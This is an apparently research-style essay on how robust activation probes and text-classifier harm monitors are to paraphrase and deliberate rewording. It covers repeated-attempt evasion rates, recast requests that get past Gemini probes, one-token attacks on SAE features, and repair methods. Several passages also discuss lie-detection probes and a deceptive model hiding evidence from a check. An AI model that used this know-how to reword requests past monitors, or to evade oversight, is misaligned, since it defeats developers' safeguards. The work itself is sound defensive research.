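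A developer can test how much a classifier depends on one feature by setting that feature to zero and measuring the change in the score. This leaves every other feature unchanged, whereas actually rewriting the text usually changes others too. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a second test, in which Gemini rewrites the text to remove the feature. For each rewrite, it records the change in the detector's score, in the target feature and in all the other active features. The same two tests would also suit a harm monitor.

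Mei and Ma did not run a plain probe on the same altered prompts, so we can't tell from their 4.2–9.5% whether a classifier on SAE features is more stable than a plain probe. Several other studies compare the two, but across datasets rather than wordings.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAE probes with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The linear probes did better, which was one reason the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE classifiers under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. They sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

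Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most such evaluations use clean labels and test data much like the training data, which could hide the benefits of SAEs. This criticism is fair for many comparisons, but not for the Google DeepMind test, which specifically used unfamiliar data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives a reason why SAE features might not help. It trained classifiers for malicious prompts on plain activations and on the 131,072 features of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the classifiers trained on features were also susceptible to dataset shortcuts. An SAE that large probably includes features for sentence form and punctuation as well as for harm. Like a plain probe, a classifier trained on these features will use whichever ones separate its training data.

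## What changes when the rewording is deliberate

Unlike someone who makes typing errors or happens to phrase a request unusually, a person who wants a harmful answer can choose words to evade the monitor. They can try one wording after another and need only one to get through, so the monitor's average miss rate is a poor guide to how often they succeed.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of rewritten harmful requests, and the misses are independent. A developer who tests one rewrite per request will find that the monitor catches 95% of them, but someone who tries 20 rewrites of a request has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past it.

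Real misses aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to catch than others. The invented monitors below all miss 5% of rewrites on average, but their misses fall on different requests.

| How the misses fall | 1 rewrite | 20 rewrites | 100 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% miss rate | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| A tenth of requests have a 41% miss rate, the rest 1% | 5% | 26% | 67% |
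| The monitor always misses 5% of requests and never the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Clustering can reverse which of two monitors performs better. A monitor that misses 4% of rewrites, spread evenly across requests, does better than the one in the last row when each request is rewritten once. After 20 rewrites per request, though, it has missed at least one version of 56% of requests, a larger share than the other monitor.

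Data on language models look most like the middle row. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to get harmful answers to 159 requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as in the calculation above. The average over all requests improved much more slowly for most models, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success per attempt. (The exception was a version of Llama 3 8B, which eventually gave way on every request.)

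Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. If the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, the share of requests that still hold out after N attempts is roughly

C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% as many requests holding out. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. Both studies counted harmful answers from models rather than misses by monitors, but the same arithmetic applies.

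Grading errors accumulate over many attempts, as faulty paraphrases do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests 100 times produced much higher reported success rates than asking once. In a manual review of the replies to 50 requests with at least one reported success, only about 42% seemed to be real successes, by an admittedly informal standard.

### When failed attempts raise alarms

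The 64% figure also assumes that nothing happens after a failed attempt. But the monitor catches every failed attempt, so at a 5% miss rate a person would set off an average of 19 alarms before the first miss. If the developer suspends the account at the third alarm, the person gets at most three attempts, and the chance of a miss falls to 1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

Developers act on accounts as well as single messages. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations and taking further measures against accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can completely block a user's identifier after a high-confidence violation, and can withdraw a whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

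A simple count of alarms would also flag honest users. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, about 8% of people who send 100 harmless messages would set off at least three alarms. The developer therefore needs to confirm alarms before acting on them, or count only those that come close together.

A suspended user may also open a new account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Because they kept reusing variants of earlier attempts, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. The monitor compares texts rather than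 activations, but an activation probe could supply the suspicion score for each request. Brown and colleagues warn that someone who works hard enough to disguise the attempts can still avoid detection.

None of this helps if the person can run private copies of the model and the monitor, because their attempts won't alert the developer.

### Gemini's probes under changed inputs

Deliberate rewording can get harmful requests past activation-based monitors. Testers can find consistent weaknesses in a strong probe without access to its weights or the model's activations.

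*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has the most useful figures, which cover probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In one test set, a language model had rewritten each harmful request, and an automated check confirmed that the answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful. The other sets contained plain requests, very long prompts, conversations that became harmful over several turns, and requests altered with published jailbreaks.

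The table compares three monitors by the share of harmful cases they missed. The selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The linear probe averages over the whole text. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model prompted to classify the text.

| Harmful test set | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
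| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Recast requests | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

Only the rewriting in the last row is close to paraphrase, and it changed the framing as well as the words. The selected probe missed five times as many rewritten requests as plain ones. That figure is an average over single rewrites, so someone who tried several would probably evade the probe more often.

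Published jailbreaks, by contrast, did not raise the selected probe's miss rate. Many jailbreaks leave the request itself intact, so at least one run of ten tokens can still score high. The linear probe averages that high score with the scores around it, which would explain why it missed so many jailbreaks and nearly all the very long prompts.

The miss rates depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Another probe missed only 3.9% of the recast requests but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

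### Optimised changes to SAE features

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the worst case for SAE features directly. They call a text's features robust if no small edit can change them much. For a text x with features z, they measure

max d(z, z′), over all x′ within a fixed number of token edits of x

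where z′ are the features of x′, and d is the share of the most active features that the two texts don't have in common. Their definition also has a second half, which is that texts far apart in wording should not have similar features.

In the experiments, an optimisation program could change or add only one token. This reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%, and could nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The program switched off a targeted feature about 90% of the time.

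These optimised changes are not paraphrases. Li and colleagues use the number of edited tokens as a stand-in for change in meaning, but changing one token can reverse the meaning of a request, and the program was not required to produce natural text. The texts were also short, typically 5 to 30 tokens, so one token was a sizeable part of each.

A separate test, much closer to natural paraphrase, used GPT-4.1-mini to write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap of active features fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, but none of the individually tested features switched on or off. The researchers had picked the features that were most or least active on each text, those furthest from the cutoff. The result therefore fits Huang and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing mostly removes features with a small margin, but it doesn't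 show whether features nearer the cutoff would switch.

The optimised changes had little effect on linear probes on the model's ordinary activations. The probes' miss rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. This suggests that the information was still in the activations and that the SAE features were the fragile part. But the program had optimised the changes against the features, not the probes, so this was a much easier test for the probes.

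### Activation probes and text classifiers

A probe can fail badly when an attack targets it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an optimised change targeting a probe for planted instructions cut the probe's detection rate from 100% to 48% at a 5% false-positive rate, while a separate text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%. The attack did not target the text classifier, so this small drop is not evidence that the classifier is harder to fool.

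In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker had. The later Gemini results are more mixed. The selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on published jailbreaks and lost to it on recast requests, although Flash needs far more compute.

Text classifiers are also sensitive to paraphrase. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied six open-source models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and found that rewording a text without changing its meaning could cause large swings in their scores. On Mishra and colleagues' rewrites, a classifier built on a small model of sentence meaning ranked requests almost as well as a linear probe. These results give little reason to expect either text classifiers or activation-based monitors to be reliably better at ignoring wording.

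Probes and text classifiers seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The probe did almost as well as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but its scores agreed less with that classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone.

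Human testers then attacked the full system, which combines a probe with a text classifier, for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The testers could use any method, so these results are evidence about attacks in general and don't measure the effect of paraphrase specifically.

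### The rewrite still has to work

A harmful user needs a rewrite that gets past the monitor but that the model still understands well enough to give a useful answer. If the rewrite hides the meaning too thoroughly, the model can't understand it either. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that attacks that got past a model's safeguards tended to make its answers less useful. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

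This protection is weakening as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under 28 jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack they tested got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers at least 92% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy.

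Most of those jailbreaks used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer. A paraphrase in plain English needs no decoding, so it probably reduces the model's performance even less.

Someone who deliberately rewords a request still needs a useful answer, so the model has to understand the request. This should help an activation-based monitor more than a separate text classifier, because the monitor reads that model's activations. The probe in He et al. became much better at detecting requests in cipher once the model had learned to read them. But Karne's softened requests showed that a model can understand a request well enough to answer it without representing it as harmful in the way a probe has learned to detect.

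## Making a monitor more invariant and what that costs

A developer whose monitor misses softened requests can train it to ignore wording or change how it reads each request. Most of these repairs have drawbacks, such as needing extra computation or making the monitor miss small edits that turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

### Small edits that matter and large ones that don't

Work on image classifiers explains how training for stability can cause such misses. Researchers often train a classifier to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than a fixed distance, assuming that such small changes never alter what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when that assumption is false.

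They call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer to it than any input with a different label. Most distances fail this test. Suppose an image of a 3 is at distance 2 from an image of a 5 and at distance 6 from another 3. A classifier trained to be stable up to distance 1 may still misclassify the other 3. One trained to be stable up to distance 6 has to label the 5 as a 3, and no distance in between avoids both mistakes.

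Counting changed words has the same problem. Adding one word to "How do I get into my email account without the password?" makes it harmful if "my" becomes "my sister's". "Is there any way to open my inbox if I don't have the login?" is still harmless, although most of the words are different. A monitor trained to keep its verdict after any one-word edit will also keep it when the user adds "sister's".

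Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and most people saw a different digit in 88% of the edited images. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

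Ordinary tests don't reveal this insensitivity, because standard digit images are clean and centred and rarely so close to an image of a different digit. Many tests of harm monitors have a similar gap. When harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, hardly any harmful prompt is one word away from a harmless one, so a monitor that misses one-word reversals can still score highly.

The tradeoff comes from choosing the wrong set of changes to ignore. A perfect monitor would ignore every true paraphrase and respond to every edit that reverses the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues got closer to the equivalent for digit classifiers by also training them on small rotations and shifts, which don't change the digit. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than a classifier with no stability training.

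### A perfect paraphrase check would be a perfect monitor

A developer could escape the tradeoff with a distance measure that always places an input closer to inputs with the same label than to inputs with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the measure, the developer could keep one labeled example of each class and classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier could build the measure by setting the distance to 0 when two inputs have the same label and 1 when they don't.

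By the same argument, deciding in general whether a rewrite keeps a request's intent is as hard as detecting the intent. Suppose a tool could always determine whether two requests have the same intent, harmful or harmless, however different their wording and topic. A developer could then build a perfect monitor by storing one harmful request and using the tool to compare every new request with it.

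Checking rewrites for training data is easier than monitoring, because the original request already has a label, the rewrites come from a known process, and slow models or people can check them in advance. The check can therefore be more accurate than the monitor, though it won't be perfect. Each rewrite that changes the correct label but keeps the old one trains the monitor not to respond to an edit that should affect its output. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) trains a text-based detector of unsupported claims on paraphrases. It warns that changes to names, quantities, times or negation can alter the correct label.

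### Synonyms and antonyms

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found the same tradeoff in text classifiers. The researchers trained all of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so these classifiers were not activation-based monitors.

A program then attacked the model in two ways. It replaced any number of words with synonyms to make the model change a correct answer, or replaced one word with its antonym to make the model keep an answer that was no longer correct. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

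| Training | Synonym errors | Antonym errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| Random synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| Synonym swaps chosen to fool the model | 22% | 57% |
| Synonym and antonym pairs | 26% | 34% |

Training with random synonym swaps cut synonym errors by more than two thirds but raised antonym errors by 6 points. Training on both synonym and antonym pairs reduced both kinds of error, but left more than twice as many synonym errors as the random swaps did. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was about 84% in every case.

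The tradeoff may not be inevitable. The method in the third row, an older one that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, removed a good part of the synonym errors without raising antonym errors. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, it even lowered BERT's antonym errors from 45% to 36%. Sensitivity may suffer only when training strongly favours stability.

The antonym figures are also somewhat too high, because using an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. When the program added or removed a negation instead, Chen and colleagues found no significant tradeoff on the first task, but they did find one on duplicate questions.

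### A paired loss for a probe

Chen and colleagues' method adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. Write x_same for a rewrite that keeps the target, x_rev for one that reverses it, and d for the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The loss is

ordinary loss + α × d(x, x_same) + β × max(0, m − d(x, x_rev))

The α term pulls paraphrases together, and the β term pushes a reversed text away until it is at least a margin m from the original. α and β weight the two terms. This version gave 27% synonym errors and 35% antonym errors. The slightly better figures in the table come from a variant that penalises the model unless the reversed text is farther from the original than the paraphrase is, by at least the margin.

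For a probe, the difference between two scores can take the place of d:

α × |s(x) − s(x_same)| + β × max(0, m − |s(x) − s(x_rev)|)

Suppose the alarm threshold is 2, α and β are both 1, and m is 3. A harmful request scores 3.0, its paraphrase 1.5 and a harmless edit of it 2.6, so the monitor misses the paraphrase and flags the harmless edit. The α term is 1.5 and the β term is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, for a total of 4.1. If training moves the three scores to 3.2, 2.9 and −0.4, the α term falls to 0.3 and the β term to 0, and the monitor classifies all three correctly. The ordinary loss is still necessary, because the β term would be just as small if the harmless edit scored 3 points above the original instead of below it.

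In a linear probe, the α term turns the weights w away from the directions in which paraphrases move the activations, and the β term turns them towards the directions in which reversals move them. Chen and colleagues could change BERT's representations, but fitting a probe doesn't change the language model. If paraphrases and reversals move the activations in the same direction, no choice of w will satisfy both terms.

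Minimizing the α term alone can produce a useless monitor, because setting w = 0 makes the term zero and gives every text the same score. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that answers questions about medical images. When trained only to give paraphrases the same answer, the model answered "Yes" to every question. Adding a term for accuracy prevented this.

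The α term may also add little to ordinary training, which already pushes texts with the same label to the same side of the decision boundary. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a similar penalty to a text classifier for user intents. Consistency went from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The second result is weak evidence because the classifier was only about 22% accurate on that dataset.

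No one seems to have published a test of the full paired loss on an activation-based monitor. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using ordinary training but adding opposing examples to the data. An earlier kind of truth probe, trained on plain and negated facts, had an AUROC of 0.105 on a test in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. The probe had mostly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

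The researchers then added questions for which obeying the system prompt meant giving the wrong answer. They included both the right and wrong answers in the training data and labelled each by whether it was true, so the obedient answer was labelled false. The new probe, which was also trained on one extra topic, scored 1.000 on the same test.

As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, that result is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove this shortcut. In a more informative test, they told Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and placed true and false answers after the same instruction. AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976. They found no sign of a drawback, but none of their tests measured stability under paraphrase.

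Good opposing pairs are also hard to collect automatically. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* notes that the most similar texts with opposite labels are often ambiguous or mislabelled, and it filters out risky pairs by comparing their similarity with that of true paraphrases. For a harm monitor, such a filter could throw out the "my sister's email account" pair, which is the kind the monitor needs, so people would have to check the closest pairs.

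### Training on paraphrases

A simpler method is to add paraphrases to the training data with the label of the original. This needs no extra computation once the monitor is running. It cut the loss from typing errors in David and colleagues' single-token probe from 12 points to 3.7. A related method for SAEs trains features to stay selected after a paraphrase, but it showed little benefit after the researchers corrected for chance.

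The closest test of training on whole paraphrases with activations used exam-style questions rather than safety data. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small neural network on the last-layer activations of Qwen3-8B to choose among six answers. Adding up to six paraphrases of each training question raised accuracy on reworded questions from 79.80% to only 80.38%.

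A fine-tuned text model gained far more. *RetiJev* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter language model to grade eye disease from written notes. Without paraphrases in its training data, the model correctly graded 99.6% of notes in the standard format and 83.0% of paraphrased notes. Adding one paraphrase per training case raised accuracy on paraphrased notes to 99.5%. On notes that a different model had paraphrased, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 97.4%.

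The size of the gain probably depends on how uniform the original data was. The eye notes had a standard format, so any paraphrase was new to the model, while Xin and colleagues' questions came from five varied datasets. Their network also had to work with fixed activations, whereas fine-tuning could change the text model. A harm probe trained on one benchmark's blunt commands may improve as much as the eye model did, but nobody seems to have tested this on an activation-based harm monitor while also checking for missed reversals.

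Real requests may be more useful than paraphrases, since they vary in ways that a paraphrasing model may not reproduce. McKenzie and colleagues added labelled examples from the kind of conversation the monitor would face. Adding 32 examples raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Someone has to collect and label these examples, which is hardest for rare and dangerous requests.

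### Averaging over several paraphrases

A monitor can also have another model rewrite each incoming request several times, score every version and average the scores. If the wording adds an independent random error to each score, averaging six versions reduces the typical error to 1/√6, or about 41%, of its original size. Averaging does not remove errors common to all the versions. For instance, if the paraphrasing model makes every version more polite, any effect of that politeness on the scores will remain in the average.

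Xin and colleagues also tested averaging. For each question, their method gives a set of possible answers, calibrated to contain the right one about 90% of the time. Rewording the question can add answers to the set or remove them. Averaging the network's outputs over six versions of each question reduced these changes by 15.8%, from 0.203 to 0.171 per question, while accuracy stayed at about 80.3%.

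Averaging can also backfire. When Xin and colleagues averaged the language model's own answer probabilities instead, the number of changes per question rose from 0.356 to 0.579.

The extra computation removes much of the reason for using a probe. With six paraphrases of a 100-token request, one model has to write about 600 tokens and the monitored model has to process them before the probe can classify the request. A developer could paraphrase only the requests that score near the threshold.

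The paraphrasing model may also remove the detail that made a request harmful. Suppose the request about a sister's email account scores 3.0 and three paraphrases score 2.6, 2.2 and −1.0, the last because it mentions only "an email account". With a threshold of 2, the original wording would raise an alarm, but the average of all four scores, 1.7, would not. The median, 2.4, would. Taking the highest score would also protect against lost details, but each extra version of a harmless request would add another chance of a false alarm.

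If a monitor predicts the model's behaviour, paraphrases of the same prompt may have different correct labels. Oldfield and colleagues found that all their monitors did worse on questions that a model had answered differently after a paraphrase, even when given the original wording. For one predictor, based on how strongly the model preferred its answer, AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other questions. Averaging over paraphrases would mix evidence about different behaviours on these harder questions.

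### Removing the directions that vary with wording

A developer can also try to remove the effect of wording from the activations instead of averaging it out. The developer subtracts each text's activation from that of its paraphrase, finds the few directions that account for most of these differences, and removes those directions from every activation before passing it to the probe. This method, called projection, adds almost no computation.

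The cost depends on how much those directions overlap with the one that separates harmful from harmless requests. Suppose the cosine between the intent direction and the wording subspace (the space that the removed directions span) is 0.6. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length that remains after projection is

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

so the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations shrinks by 20%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much noise disappears with it. Say the gap is 4, the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to wording, and wording adds variation with standard deviation σ along a single direction, which the projection removes. The gap measured in standard deviations of the score is then

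before: 4 / √(1 + 0.36σ²)

after: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

Projection improves the separation from 2.6 to 3.2 if σ is 2, reduces it from 3.8 to 3.2 if σ is 0.5, and makes no difference if σ is 1.25. A probe that gives the wording direction less weight without deleting it can do better than either projection or the original probe, reaching 3.4 when σ is 2. Training on paraphrases lets the probe learn such weights, so projection makes most sense when there is too little labelled data for that.

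No published work seems to test projection on a safety monitor. The closest evidence comes from Acevedo and colleagues, who matched sentences with their paraphrases more often after removing a component for sentence structure. *The Confidence Manifold* found that rewording accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the directions that its correctness probe used. Projection would help little in that case, but the rewording only added stock phrases to the start of an answer.

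Softened requests would be a harder case. Karne made a text classifier flag nearly every indirect harmful request just by adding a direction for bluntness to its activations. That direction must overlap heavily with whatever the classifier uses to detect harm, so removing it to reduce the dependence on blunt wording could also remove much of the signal for harm.

### Asking the model a question first

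In what Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, the system adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt. This encourages the model to gather the relevant information at that token, however the user phrased the request. The fixed text that David and colleagues added to protect a probe from typos works in a similar way.

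On GPT-4o, prompted probes beat plain last-token probes, especially with few labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing also tested how well probes trained on English text generalised to other languages, and how well probes trained on conversations generalised to other text. Prompted probes did at least as well as plain ones in these tests, which is encouraging for paraphrase, although the researchers did not test it.

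Adding a question to the text requires another pass through the model. If the question comes both before and after the text, the model has to process the whole text again for every topic. For a 1,000-token text and five topics with 30 tokens of instructions each, that is 5,150 extra tokens. If the questions come only at the end, all five topics can share one pass over the text, which reduces the total to 1,150 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that this worked almost as well.

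The method can fail at lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on the model's reply to the question in the title. The probe worked well on lies the model had been prompted to tell. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was only 0.65, where chance is 0.5, though two earlier detectors scored no higher than 0.52.

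Von Klinski and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on models playing a character. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When the model gave both true and false answers under the character's instructions, AUROC fell to 0.328, so the probe usually ranked a true and a false answer in the wrong order. A possible reason is that the character also receives the question and may stand by the false claim.

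The benefit also varies between models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added a follow-up exchange about truthfulness before applying a lie detector. This helped a lot on one dataset, a little on another and not at all on a third for Llama, but made detection worse for Qwen.

Tillman and Mossing also warn that a monitoring question could reveal the check to a model that might deceive its developers, and the model could then hide the evidence. A plain probe adds no text, so it can't reveal the check.

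### Passing uncertain cases to a second monitor

A developer can also accept an imperfect probe and have a slower language model judge the doubtful cases. McKenzie and colleagues tested such a two-stage system for high-stakes conversations, where the model's answer could do serious harm. The probe scored every conversation, and a language model then scored a fixed share of them, those with probe scores closest to the median. For these, the system averaged the two scores.

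In the combined system, sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave about the same AUROC as running that model on all of them, with less compute. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two misclassify different conversations. But the best language model caught only 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 43% for the probe.

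The system can't correct errors that the probe makes with confidence, and many errors from wording may be of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. One described collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and the probe classed it as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". Jokes and ethical-sounding phrases such as "responsible money laundering" sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. A request for ways to harass people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary. These errors occurred even though the researchers had already removed training examples whose labels could be predicted from single words. They don't report how often each error occurs.

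Choosing cases near the median also works better in their test than it would in real use. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two classes. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the median request is harmless, and the system would use its budget on clearly harmless requests. A developer would instead have to forward every request that scores above a low threshold.

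That threshold may need to be very low to catch softened requests. Based on the averages from Karne's tests of Latent Guard, softening would lower the score of a refused blunt request to about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to catch that request would also send about 14% of harmless requests to the language model, compared with about 5.5% of exchanges in Anthropic's trial. The language model would then have to recognise the softened request as harmful, and text classifiers are also sensitive to paraphrase.
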